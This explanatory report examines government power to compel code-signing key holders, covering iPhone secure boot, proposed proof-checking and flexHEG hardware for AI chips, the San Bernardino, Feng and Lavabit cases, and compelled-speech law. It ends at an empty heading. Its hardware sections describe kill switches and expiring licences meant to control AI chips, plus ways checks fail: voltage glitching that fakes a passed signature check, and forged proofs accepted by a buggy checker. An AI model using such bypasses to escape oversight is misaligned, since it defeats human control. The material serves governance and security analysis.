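# Government compulsion of signing key holders to approve or withhold code

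## What power does a signing key give, and who would hold one for proof-checking hardware?

Code signing attaches a mathematical mark to software so that a device can check who approved it. Phones, tablets, games consoles and many other computers load their lowest-level software only if it bears the mark of one particular body, usually the maker. This keeps out thieves and malware, but it also gives that body the final say over what a great many machines will run. A government that can give that body orders can use this power too.

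In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to sign a weakened version of its software for one iPhone, and laws in Britain and Australia let officials demand technical help from companies in broader terms. The worry that a government could compel a signature also applies to proof-checking hardware, a proposed kind of chip that would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it meets a safety rule. The design still needs several signatures as well as the proof, and someone has to make each of them.

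### How a signature works

A signer owns a pair of matching numbers. One is the signing key (textbooks say "private key"), which the signer keeps secret. The other is the public key, which anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the rulebook that the US standards agency publishes for federal signatures, describes what happens between them. The signer first runs the file through a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short string, the digest. Altering a single byte of the file gives a different digest. The signer's computer then combines the digest with the signing key, and the output is the signature. A device that receives the file computes the digest again for itself and tests it against the signature with the public key:

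    signature = Sign(signing key, hash(file))
    Verify(public key, hash(file), signature) = yes or no

Only someone with the signing key can run the first line, while anyone can run the second. According to NIST, the security of the whole system therefore depends on the key staying secret.

Whoever receives a signature can also show it to a third party as proof of which key made it, and the key's owner cannot easily disown it later. But the signature proves only that the key was used, so a device cannot distinguish a signature that a court forced a company to make from one the company made willingly.

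### How a phone checks its software

The software that a device loads first, and that controls everything loaded after it, is its firmware. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how an iPhone makes sure that its firmware is Apple's:

1. When the owner turns the phone on, the main processor runs a small program from the Boot ROM, a piece of read-only memory. Apple writes this program into the chip during fabrication and nobody can change it afterwards. It contains Apple's public key.
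2. The Boot ROM program uses that key to check that the next program, iBoot, carries Apple's signature, and only then loads it.
3. iBoot does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it.

The cellular modem runs a similar check on its own software, and so does the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the phone's secrets. If iBoot fails the check, the phone enters recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

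This chain checks who signed the code, not what the code does. A device will load a version of iBoot with a security hole if Apple signed it, and will reject a flawless version signed by somebody else. The same signing key therefore gives its holder the power both to admit code and to exclude it.

Apple can control which versions a phone installs, and it approves each installation separately. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, a phone that wants a new version sends an Apple server the digests of the parts to be installed, a random number to stop anyone replaying an old answer, and the chip's unique identifier. The server compares the digests with a list of versions that Apple currently permits. If they match, it adds the chip's identifier and signs the result. Because the signature covers the identifier, an approval for one phone does not work on another. Apple can also stop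 phones from installing an old version, such as one with known security holes, by no longer signing it. Both pages are part of Apple's platform security guide, and Apple (2026) issued an edition of the guide in January.

These features improve security, but a government might want the same controls. The switch that retires an insecure old release could also block a new release that officials dislike, and a signature tied to a single chip could approve special software for one suspect's phone.

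Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study for AI chips that can attest to how they are used, that an attacker without the signing key can sometimes make the signature check wrongly pass by disturbing the device's voltage at the moment of the check. This attack requires physical access to the device, whereas the signing key works remotely on every device of its kind.

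### Five things a state can demand

A government that wants to use a signer's power can make at least five different demands:

1. Sign this code. A court tells a phone maker to sign a version of its software that lets the police guess passcodes without limit.
2. Hand over the key. An agency takes a copy of the signing key and from then on signs its own firmware.
3. Build and keep a capability. A ministry tells the maker to keep a tool for opening its phones ready at all times, and to update the tool with each new model.
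4. Do not sign, or revoke. A regulator tells the maker to refuse a release that adds stronger encryption, or to cancel its approval of one already out.
5. Change the rule by which code is judged. A government tells the body that sets a chip's safety rule to require every messaging program to keep a copy for the police.

A demand to sign particular code is compelled approval. So are most demands for a standing capability, since the tool will not run without a signature. A demand to refuse, delay or revoke a signature is compelled withholding. Key handover is a separate category because it lets the state sign code without the company. A company ordered to sign still sees each item, can object to it, and can confine it to one device. Once the state has the key, the company may not even learn what the state has signed.

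At start-up, an iPhone checks only whether Apple signed the code, so changing that rule hardly comes up. Rule changes matter much more for a device that accepts or rejects programs based on what they do, because one altered rule would apply to every later program, whoever wrote it.

### Hardware that checks proofs

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto about controlling very capable AI, gives the fullest description of proof-checking hardware, which would work for any software. It proposes that powerful hardware stop relying on trust in whoever wrote the program. Instead, each program would come with a proof that it satisfies a specification, a formal statement of what the program must or must not do. A small checker on the hardware would go through the proof step by step, and the hardware would run the program only if every step held.

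The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding one can be very hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro's favourite example of an easy check is the checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, which takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI could therefore write the program and the proof, but not the checker, and they want people, with AI assistance, to keep charge of the specification.

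They use three terms. Proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that can produce on demand a proof that it meets certain formal specifications. A provable contract is secure hardware that controls some action by checking a specification before the action happens. Examples would be a graphics chip that refuses unproved programs and a DNA synthesiser that refuses unproved orders. The word "contract" comes from blockchain "smart contracts" and doesn't imply that anyone has agreed to anything. A provable meta-contract is secure hardware that controls how people create and change the provable contracts beneath it. It might fix a voting procedure for amendments, or require every contract to obey local law. Its update rule is the test that a new specification or checker must pass before the hardware accepts it.

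Linux already uses a modest form of proof-carrying code. Users can load small programs into its kernel, and a built-in analyser first tries to verify that each program is safe. It sometimes rejects safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two blocks of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. The first block takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u*, and the program limits its length to 800 − *u*, so it cannot run past the end of the space. But the analyser tracks the second block's start and length separately. Since each could be anything from 0 to 800, it calculates that their sum could be 1,600 and rejects the program.

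A proof solves this problem. The kernel writes a formula for the bad case: *u* lies between 0 and 800, *and* the second block ends beyond byte 800. If no value of *u* makes the formula true, the bad case cannot happen. A solver outside the kernel, which nobody has to trust, produces a proof that the formula contradicts itself. The proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, most of which deal with how the machine stores numbers. The main argument is that *u* and −*u* cancel, so the block ends at exactly 800, while the formula requires it to end beyond 800. The checker in the kernel replays the steps and reaches the contradiction, and the analyser then accepts the write it had refused. In one version of the system, the compiler packs such proofs into the program file in advance. In another, the kernel pauses while loading the program to get the proof.

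Since anybody can supply the proof, all the trust rests on the checker. The Linux checker that Cai and colleagues examined has about 5,000 lines of C, so the 300-line figure looks like a best case. They found 13 bugs in it. It accepted some steps without checking them, and they showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of correctness and runs somewhat faster. But its guarantee depends on parts they had to take on trust, including the C compiler and the portion of the kernel that writes the formula. Checkers will need repairs, so a device needs a way to tell a genuine repair from a malicious one.

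### How much of this exists in 2026

Complete proof-checking hardware is still a proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves wrote that some of its components "don't yet exist", and only separate parts have appeared since.

According to Cai and colleagues, the Linux work has let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject. But it is software, and it proves only narrow properties, such as that a program stays inside its own memory. A specification like "this program does not help anyone to build a weapon" is far broader.

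Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports that one person directing AI agents on consumer subscriptions went from application code to a small processor design, sent off for manufacture, in five weeks. No person needed to read the proofs, because the kernel of the proof system Lean, a small trusted program, checked all of them. Verification was weaker for the hardware. In the design he submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells (31.9%) were generated from machine-checked sources, and the agents wrote the hardware code for the rest directly. No general public tool could yet translate ordinary chip-design code into Lean, so he had to use a different automatic check for the later stages. The chip is an ordinary processor that does not check proofs before running programs.

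The closest thing to a full chip proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, an extra processor attached to an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure to check that the chip's work complies with agreed rules. It would check claims about workloads, such as how much computation went into training a model, but would not require a proof for each program. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call it "a proposed technology". In their technical study, Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer begins serious work, chips with the feature built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it at the frontier of AI. That includes one to four years to get the feature into the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to fall out of use. Adding parts to existing chips could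 be quicker, perhaps two to four years if all goes smoothly. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly backed research programme to build this kind of hardware, which suggests it is still at an early stage.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a software prototype in which a rule-enforcing module sits between an AI and the machinery it controls. In a test, the language model GPT-4o-mini planned routes across small grid maps. On its own, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps and 10% of the time on 7×7 maps. When the module blocked illegal moves and made the model try again, the model succeeded every time. The module checks individual commands against rules, so it too falls short of proof-carrying code. The prototype is useful here because its designers had to specify exactly who signs what.

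### Where a signature survives

A proof establishes that a program meets a specification, but it cannot establish that the device holds the right specification or that its proof checker is genuine. In nearly every design, the hardware relies on signatures for those facts. The device may require signatures on the checker's firmware, the specification, updates to either of them, and the keys by which devices identify themselves. Any body whose signature the device requires at one of these points is a certifying authority, as Apple is for the iPhone.

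The checker is a program, so it must be authenticated before its results can be trusted. In Wang and colleagues' prototype, the developer of the enforcement module signs it with one key, and the device refuses to load the module if even a byte has changed. The designers list the leak of a signing key among the possible attacks on their system, since whoever had the key could pass off a malicious module as the real one. Their defence is to generate the key inside a chip that never releases it. This makes the key much harder to steal but doesn't protect against a government order to the person holding the chip. The prototype was designed to defend against a hostile AI with no physical access, so court orders were outside its scope.

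A maker could do without this signature by writing the checker permanently into the chip, as Apple does with its Boot ROM. But the maker could not then fix bugs in the checker on chips already made, and the 13 bugs in the Linux checker suggest there could be some.

The specification poses a problem beyond authenticity. According to Hickey, no proof checker, however good, can settle whether the specification says what people want or whether a proved statement means what its reader thinks it means. Wang and colleagues formally prove that every command leaving their module is acceptable, but their proof assumes that humans have written adequate rules.

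They propose that a policymaking body sign the rules with a second key, and suggest that for self-driving cars this could be the government agency in charge of traffic. The state would then hold the key itself and would not need to compel anyone to sign. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy government-appointed experts. They say that society would agree on the standards and hardware would enforce them automatically, but not whose key would mark a standard as agreed. I think Hickey's five weeks make the question more pressing, because as AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the decision moves into the choice of specification.

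Each update also needs signatures. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to accept a change only if enough pre-agreed parties have signed it, such as any *k* out of *n*, which divides the power to approve updates. Different changes could need different numbers of signatures. Their design also lets an update change the rules for accepting later updates, including who may approve them and how many approvals they need. Anyone who can get such an update signed can therefore change those rules.

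An owner might decline to install an update. To prevent that, Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire and must be renewed regularly. Each licence would name the oldest version of the rules still allowed, and a chip without a valid licence would stop working. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a similar "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens without which a chip cannot run, and they openly present it as a kill switch for AI. Whoever issues the licences or tokens can halt the chips by not issuing more, which makes it unusually easy for a government to compel withholding.

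Finally, each chip would hold a device identity key and use it to sign certificates stating which guarantees it has met. Without this key, outsiders could not tell the chip from an ordinary computer imitating it. The chip makes the signatures, but people control the list of public keys that outsiders consult to decide which chips are real. Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to supply this list in the ordinary case. Whoever controls the list could cut a genuine chip off from the others by removing its key, or get a counterfeit trusted by adding one. For chips that several countries have to rely on, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them.

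## What was Apple ordered to sign in the San Bernardino case, and how did it end?

The best-documented attempt to compel a signing key holder concerned one iPhone 5C, which San Bernardino County in California had given its employee Syed Rizwan Farook for work. In December 2015 Farook took part in a shooting that killed 14 people. He died, and the FBI seized the phone. Agents had a search warrant and the county's consent, but not the passcode.

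Guessing the passcode was risky because the phone's security protocols erased its data after ten tries, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, a summary of the case and its filings. If the passcode had four digits, ten random guesses out of 10,000 possibilities gave the agents one chance in a thousand. On 16 February 2016, prosecutors asked for an order making Apple remove the obstacles to guessing. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed it the same day, before Apple could reply.

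### What the order required

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) is three pages long. Pym did not ask Apple for the passcode, or for the data. She told the company to provide "reasonable technical assistance" that would do three things:

1. Bypass or disable the auto-erase function, whether or not Farook had switched it on.
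2. Let the FBI send guesses to the phone electronically, through its port or over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or some other connection.
3. Stop the phone's software from adding any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself imposes.

With all three in place, agents could connect a computer and have it try every passcode in turn.

The order also suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing its operating system or stored data. Apple would code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it would load only on that phone. The FBI could load the file at a government site, or Apple could load it on its own premises and give agents remote access to guess the passcode. Apple could use another method if the government agreed, and had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome. In its court filings,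 Apple (2016) called the software GovtOS.

FBI engineers could not write such software themselves, because an iPhone will not run it without Apple's signature. Prosecutors made this point in the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, 2016), and Apple's lawyers had already agreed with it in a New York case. The FBI also lacked Apple's source code, the human-readable text of its programs. Prosecutors had not asked for the code or the signing key, though they said in a footnote that handing them over might be an alternative if Apple preferred it. They were therefore seeking to compel Apple to approve software, on paper for only one device.

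### Could the tool stay on one phone?

Apple's server includes the phone's identifier, called the ECID, in each approval, so a file signed for Farook's phone would not run on any other. Editing the ECID to match a second phone would invalidate the signature, and only Apple could make a new one.

Prosecutors relied on this mechanism to argue that the order was modest. They wrote that hackers who stole the finished file could use it only to unlock Farook's phone. Signing the file would not reveal Apple's key either, since Apple signs every public software release without revealing it.

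Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, answered in a sworn statement that the government had misunderstood how Apple makes software. Apple builds one operating system for each model, not each phone, and adds the device-specific signature only at installation. Once GovtOS existed, he wrote, Apple or a malicious actor with sufficient access would probably need "only minutes" to prepare it for another phone of the same model.

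The two accounts are compatible. The signed file would have been useless on any other phone, as prosecutors maintained, but almost all the work was in writing GovtOS, which Apple would have to do only once. After that, a thief would need both GovtOS and a way to get Apple's signature on it, while a second court would need only to order another signature.

Other courts were almost certain to receive similar requests. FBI Director James Comey told Congress that he would "of course" use the same law again in future cases, and Apple cited testimony about thousands of locked phones that police had yet to deal with. Susan Landau, a security expert who testified at the same hearing, warned that routine use would make the tool easier for a sophisticated enemy to steal.

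Prosecutors replied that Apple already guards its source code and signing key, so it could guard this tool too. They also wrote that the code need never leave Apple's possession. Apple could probably have kept GovtOS in-house, but the order did not guarantee this. It mentioned giving the FBI a signed file and allowed the FBI to load that file at a government facility.

### The All Writs Act

No statute required phone makers to help the police open locked phones, so prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them exercise the authority they already have, as long as those orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". They argued that the court had issued a search warrant and needed Apple's help to make it effective.

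The government's main precedent was *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order making a telephone company help the FBI install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a line. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order placed on it, and whether the government needed its help. Apple and the government argued over the same three factors.

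The U.S. Attorney's Office argued that Apple remained closely connected to its phones long after selling them. Apple owned and licensed the operating system, sent out updates and, most importantly, controlled what software the phones could run by signing it. The office added that New York Telephone's lines had merely happened to be hard to reach discreetly, whereas Apple had designed the barriers that were stopping the FBI. Apple replied that the telephone company was a public utility whose own equipment was being used in a continuing crime. Apple said it neither owned nor possessed Farook's phone, the crime was over, and a software licence had never been enough to connect a company to a customer's offence.

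Apple estimated the burden of complying at two to four weeks of work for six to ten employees, or 12 to 40 person-weeks. Prosecutors compared this with Apple's workforce of more than 100,000 and annual revenue above $200 billion, and offered to pay reasonable costs.

Apple objected more to the nature of the work than to the hours it would take. The Supreme Court had noted that pen registers were not "offensive" to the telephone company, which used them to check bills and detect fraud. Apple, by contrast, had never built anything like GovtOS and considered it too dangerous to build. Apple also argued that being forced to sign it would be compelled speech, since the company would be endorsing code it believed unsafe.

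The parties disagreed about whether the court should count future orders as part of the burden on Apple. Prosecutors pointed out that the Supreme Court had known in 1977 that more pen-register orders would follow, yet had weighed only the burden of the order under review. Apple cited a Ninth Circuit case in which the judges had considered a telephone trace together with other court-ordered traces. The government had the stronger argument from precedent, but its approach works poorly for signing. If the first order creates the tool and later orders require only a signature, a court that looks at each order separately will never weigh the burden created by the tool's existence.

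Apple feared that foreign governments would then demand the same software. Prosecutors answered that this pressure came from Apple's decision to do business abroad. They said China had asked for information on more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015 and that Apple had supplied data 74% of the time. Apple replied that it had answered lawful requests for data it could already reach, and that it had never built a back door for any country. The figures show that Apple obeys foreign law, but not how it would respond to a foreign order to write and sign an unlocking tool.

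Prosecutors argued that Apple's help was necessary to carry out the warrant because the phone would run only software Apple had signed. Apple answered that they had not shown that other agencies or outside specialists could not get into the phone. It quoted Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, who believed the National Security Agency could. After the shooting, the FBI had the county reset the password to Farook's iCloud account, which Apple said had prevented a possible new backup. Comey called the reset a mistake. Prosecutors maintained that it made no difference, because agents had found the phone switched off and it would not back up until someone entered the passcode.

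The government's arguments on closeness and necessity both depended on Apple's exclusive control of the signature. The same reasoning would apply to almost any certifying authority, because the more completely one body controls what a device will accept, the closer it is to that device and the more the government needs its help. Such a signer would have to rely mainly on the burden factor to resist an order.

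### Had courts already made companies write code?

Apple argued that no court had ever used the Act to make a private company build software for the government. Prosecutors called this false and cited two appeals-court decisions about tracing telephone calls.

In *Mountain Bell* (1980), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, upheld an order that required a telephone company to trace incoming calls. The company had to program twelve computers to do this, which slowed them down, and it had objected to the drain on its staff and the risk of malfunctions. The Third Circuit had upheld a similar order in 1979, despite a complaint that the work went well beyond what the 1977 case had involved.

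Apple's lawyers reviewed the records of those cases. In *Mountain Bell*, the "programming" was a technician typing at a teletypewriter, and the government told the court that the only burden was a large number of printouts. In the Third Circuit case, entering the instructions took less than a minute. Both companies already used the tracing function themselves, to locate faults or to help customers who were receiving nuisance calls. The Ninth Circuit had also described its holding as "a narrow one" that did not authorise imposing duties wholesale on third parties.

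Apple has the better reading of these cases, though they do rule out a blanket claim that courts can never make a company reprogram its computers. The judges ordered companies to use an existing function to trace a particular telephone number. Prosecutors wrote in a footnote that the tracing programs had undoubtedly taken longer to develop than to enter, but those judges had not ordered anyone to develop them. Apple would have had to design, test and sign a new tool to defeat protections it had deliberately put in place.

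### What a 1994 wiretap law had to do with it

Congress had already legislated on how far companies must go to help with surveillance. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls. Everyone agreed that CALEA did not require Apple to unlock phones. Apple argued that it also barred courts from imposing that requirement under another law.

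Apple relied on three limits in CALEA. The statute does not authorise police agencies to require any specific design from providers of electronic communication services, and Apple counted as one because of iMessage and FaceTime. It also exempts "information services" from the duty to assist. Even a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. Apple argued that it would be odd for a company Congress had exempted to face heavier duties than the carriers Congress had regulated. It also quoted Louis Freeh, then the FBI director, who had told a senator in 1994 that if the bits arrived encrypted, "that is my problem".

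Prosecutors replied that CALEA concerns the interception of communications in transit, while the FBI wanted data stored on a phone. They argued that CALEA's design clause restricts only the powers CALEA gives to agencies, whereas Pym had acted as a court under the All Writs Act. That act, they said, remains available unless Congress has specifically addressed the matter.

Prosecutors had a strong argument about the wording of the design clause, because a statute that "does not authorize" something does not necessarily forbid it. Apple's stronger argument was that CALEA and the other surveillance statutes together form a deliberate scheme, and that Congress had left companies like Apple out of it. A judge in New York had already accepted a version of that argument by the time the two sides were exchanging these briefs.

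### The New York ruling

On 29 February 2016, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone belonging to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty to a methamphetamine conspiracy. The request was much milder than the one in California because Feng's phone ran iOS 7, an older system that Apple could already unlock. Apple had bypassed passcodes in response to such orders at least 70 times and had supplied the wording for them. It began to object only after Orenstein declined to rule on the government's application without hearing from the company.

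Orenstein thought it a close call whether CALEA and related statutes, read together, barred the order, but he held that the government would lose even if they did not. The government argued that a court could use the All Writs Act to order anything Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein replied that this would make the Act's phrase "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" mean only "not illegal". He gave the example of a bill to authorise these orders that every member of Congress voted against. On the government's theory, a court could still issue the orders, because rejecting a bill is not the same as passing a prohibition. He doubted that the Congress of 1789, which included many of the Constitution's drafters, had meant to give judges that much legislative power.

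Orenstein's inference from Congress's inaction is the most disputable part of the opinion. Congress had spent years discussing whether to extend CALEA and had not done so, and on the day prosecutors filed the Feng application, Comey announced that the administration was not seeking legislation. But Orenstein also listed three bills from 2015 that would have forbidden orders of this kind, and Congress had not passed those either. The U.S. Attorney's Office argued in California that such silence proves nothing, and that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 1977.

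Orenstein also found that all three factors favoured Apple:

- Feng had used his own property to commit his crimes, so Apple was too remote from them. Apple was not obstructing the search, only declining to help with it.
- The burden included the dozen similar requests then pending as well as the work on this phone. He had asked the government whether a court could make an unwilling drug company supply lethal injections, and he found its answer evasive. If prosecutors could identify no limit, he reasoned, they could not show that the burden was reasonable.
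- The government had not proved that it needed Apple. Two months before it filed the application, it had told another court that Homeland Security had a tool for getting past iPhone passcodes. It later said that using the tool on Feng's phone might erase the data. After so many conflicting statements, Orenstein would not rely on any one of them.

He gave no opinion on whether the government should have such a power, which he thought was for legislators to decide. Because he was a magistrate judge, his opinion did not bind Pym or anyone else, and the government sought review by a district judge. But his reasoning would apply more strongly to GovtOS, since Apple would have had to create it from scratch.

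### How both cases ended without an answer

Pym had scheduled a hearing for 22 March 2016. The day before, the government asked her to postpone it because an "outside party" might be able to open the phone. On 28 March the government told the court that it had obtained the data and no longer needed Apple's help, and the next day Pym vacated her order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, no party prevailed. Pym never ruled on Apple's objections, so the case left no precedent.

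The New York dispute outlasted the California one by a few weeks, and Apple (2016) was still filing arguments there on 15 April. A week later, prosecutors told the court that somebody had given them Feng's passcode, and they withdrew their request too. In both cases, the government had insisted that it needed Apple's help and then found another way into the phone.

The Justice Department's Inspector General published an inquiry into the California search in March 2018. He found no evidence that the FBI could already open the phone when Comey testified and prosecutors first went to court, so their statements were not inaccurate at the time. But the FBI's technical units communicated poorly, and the unit handling Farook's phone had not pursued every avenue. The head of another unit learned of the problem only days before the government applied for the order. He knew one of his regular vendors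 was roughly 90% of the way to a solution and asked it to prioritize the work.

The inquiry also recorded that the head of the unit responsible for the phone was frustrated when the vendor's success ended the case against Apple. A senior FBI official had worried that the unit head did not really want a technical solution because he hoped for a favourable ruling. The Inspector General did not find that anyone had concealed a working method, but his findings support Apple's complaint that the FBI had not exhausted its alternatives. They also show a weakness in the necessity test. A judge has to rely largely on what the agency knows about its own resources, and the people informing the court had not asked all of their colleagues.

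### The All Writs Act since 2016

The next public confrontation followed a shooting in December 2019, when a Saudi air force trainee killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI could not open his two iPhones, and Attorney General William Barr publicly urged Apple to help. In May 2020 Barr and the FBI announced that the bureau had got into the phones without Apple, and criticised the company for refusing to help. The dispute ended without an order, so again no court had to decide whether Apple could be made to sign unlocking software.

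Congress has not settled the matter either. The Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, introduced in the Senate in 2020, would have created a statutory duty to help with locked devices, but it did not pass. Such failures strengthen the signer's position under Orenstein's reasoning but make no difference under the government's.

No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether the All Writs Act allows a judge to make a device maker write and sign new code. The older kind of order, which requires a company to use a method it already has, has firmer precedent, though Orenstein refused to issue even that. Public records may not show all such orders. Orenstein noted that when prosecutors applied for the Feng order in 2015, such proceedings had always taken place out of public view, and the California dispute became widely known only because Apple fought a public order.

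## What protects a US company that refuses to sign or to hand over its key?

A company that refuses to sign may instead face a demand for its source code and signing key. Prosecutors raised this possibility with Apple in footnote 9 of their March 2016 brief. With the code and key, the FBI could have tried to write and sign its own unlocking software, and Apple could no longer have objected to doing the work.

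In that footnote, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California said it had not demanded the code or the key, which it called Apple's "private electronic signature", because it expected Apple to find such a request "less palatable". It added that handing them over might mean less work for Apple's programmers. The office cited a 2014 appeals decision that upheld penalties against an email company for failing to surrender an encryption key.

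Apple took the footnote as a threat and replied in its own footnote that carrying it out would have "catastrophic security implications". The prosecutors did not really dispute the stakes, and two pages after footnote 9 they called the code and the key "the keys to the kingdom". They also argued that the FBI might fail even with both, since an Apple engineer had said that outsiders would know too little about Apple's software. That makes footnote 9 hard to read as a practical plan for getting into one phone.

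### The Lavabit case

The decision that prosecutors cited concerned Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI obtained a pen register order to record who was exchanging messages with one customer, and when. The customer was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked documents from the National Security Agency. The court kept his name secret, but the government later revealed it by accident.

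Lavabit encrypted its connections with customers, so a recording device on its line would have captured only scrambled data. The FBI therefore demanded the private keys that protected those connections, and in July it obtained a search warrant for them. Lavabit used the same keys for everybody, so whoever held them could unscramble every customer's traffic. Prosecutors promised to filter out everything except the target's data. Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, offered to write code to collect the target's data and to hand over the data after 60 days, for $2,000. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time.

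On 1 August Judge Claude Hilton rejected Levison's objections and gave him a day to comply. Levison sent the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type. Prosecutors complained that agents would have to type in 2,560 characters without a mistake, and Hilton fined Levison $5,000 a day until he supplied the keys in electronic form. Levison refused for two days, then supplied the keys and shut Lavabit down. A gag order prevented him from telling his customers why.

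In April 2014 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the government may demand a company's private keys. Levison argued on appeal that the pen register law, which requires providers to give the "information, facilities, and technical assistance" needed to install the device, did not cover keys. The judges held that he had lost the right to raise this argument because his only objection before Hilton had been that the keys would expose all his customers. They did not review the search warrant because the pen register order was enough to support the contempt finding.

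The case shows that a court will punish a company for withholding a key that a judge has ordered it to hand over, but not that the order was lawful. It also shows how quickly a small company can lose its best arguments. Levison had about five weeks between the first order and the fine, and he spent part of that time without a lawyer.

A signing key would give the government more power than Lavabit's keys did. Lavabit could have replaced its keys, but Apple cannot replace the public key in the Boot ROM of phones it has already sold. If the government took the matching signing key, Apple could not lock it out of those phones. Apple also could not easily shut down, as Levison shut down Lavabit, because its customers need new signatures for every security update.

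### Is a forced signature forced speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things they do not believe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that schools could not force children to salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his licence plate. Apple and its supporters argued that a court could not force a company to sign code for the same reason.

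The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made the argument about signatures most directly, in a brief for 46 technologists, including Martin Hellman and Ron Rivest, who helped to invent digital signatures. EFF argued that a signer tells people it endorses what it has signed, and that the mathematics makes this endorsement very hard to forge. Pym's order would therefore have forced Apple to verifiably endorse code it thought dangerous. EFF compared this to making Apple write a letter in favour of back doors and sign it.

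Apple also claimed protection for the code itself. Its engineers choose a programming language, data structures and algorithms, and write comments explaining the code, so two teams would write the same tool differently. Apple said it had taken a public position on privacy when it designed its phone software, and that the order would force it to write code expressing the government's opposing view. It argued that if this were lawful, the state could also force an artist to paint a poster.

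The U.S. Attorney's Office replied that courts routinely compel speech, for example by making witnesses testify, and that Apple itself had once asked a judge to make Samsung hand over source code. It argued that the order specified what the software had to do but left Apple free to write whatever comments it liked, and that the code had no audience because nobody outside the company would ever see it. The office concluded that the order compelled conduct, namely removing barriers from one phone, and affected speech only incidentally.

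For this last point, the government relied on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools objected to hosting military recruiters whose policies they opposed. The Supreme Court ruled against the schools, partly because nobody would think a school agreed with every recruiter on its campus. Prosecutors said the public would likewise understand that Apple had written the code because a court ordered it to.

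Earlier rulings on software offer some support to each side. EFF cited *Bernstein*, in which a Ninth Circuit panel decided in 1999 that a mathematician's encryption source code was protected expression. But the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so it has no force as precedent. EFF also cited *Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Under that approach, a company can raise a speech claim but will often lose, since the government need only show that it has a substantial interest and is not burdening speech much more than necessary.

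The Supreme Court has since become more receptive to compelled-speech claims. In *303 Creative* (2023) it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. That helps a company that objects to writing custom code, but both sides in the case had agreed that the designer's sites were expressive. Prosecutors would not concede that about a passcode tool. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court said that platforms exercise editorial judgment when they choose which posts to display. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), however, it upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok or its removal from American app stores. The justices assumed that the law raised First Amendment questions, but they applied the less demanding test and deferred to Congress on national security.

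No court appears to have decided whether a forced digital signature is forced speech. The argument that it is seems weak if it rests only on the signature as a number that unlocks a device, and stronger if people rely on the signature as a promise. Secrecy strengthens the argument further, because the prosecutors' reply, based on *FAIR*, depends on the public knowing that a court made Apple act. The public can't know this if the court forbids Apple to mention the order.

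The level of scrutiny could decide a case like Apple's. If a judge treated the order as compelled speech and applied strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that it had no less restrictive way to get the data. It could not have shown this in the San Bernardino case, because an outside vendor opened the phone.

The compelled-speech argument gives little protection to a company ordered to hand over its key. The company doesn't endorse anything by delivering a file, much as it doesn't by answering a subpoena, although the government can then use the key to sign software in the company's name.

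### The due process argument

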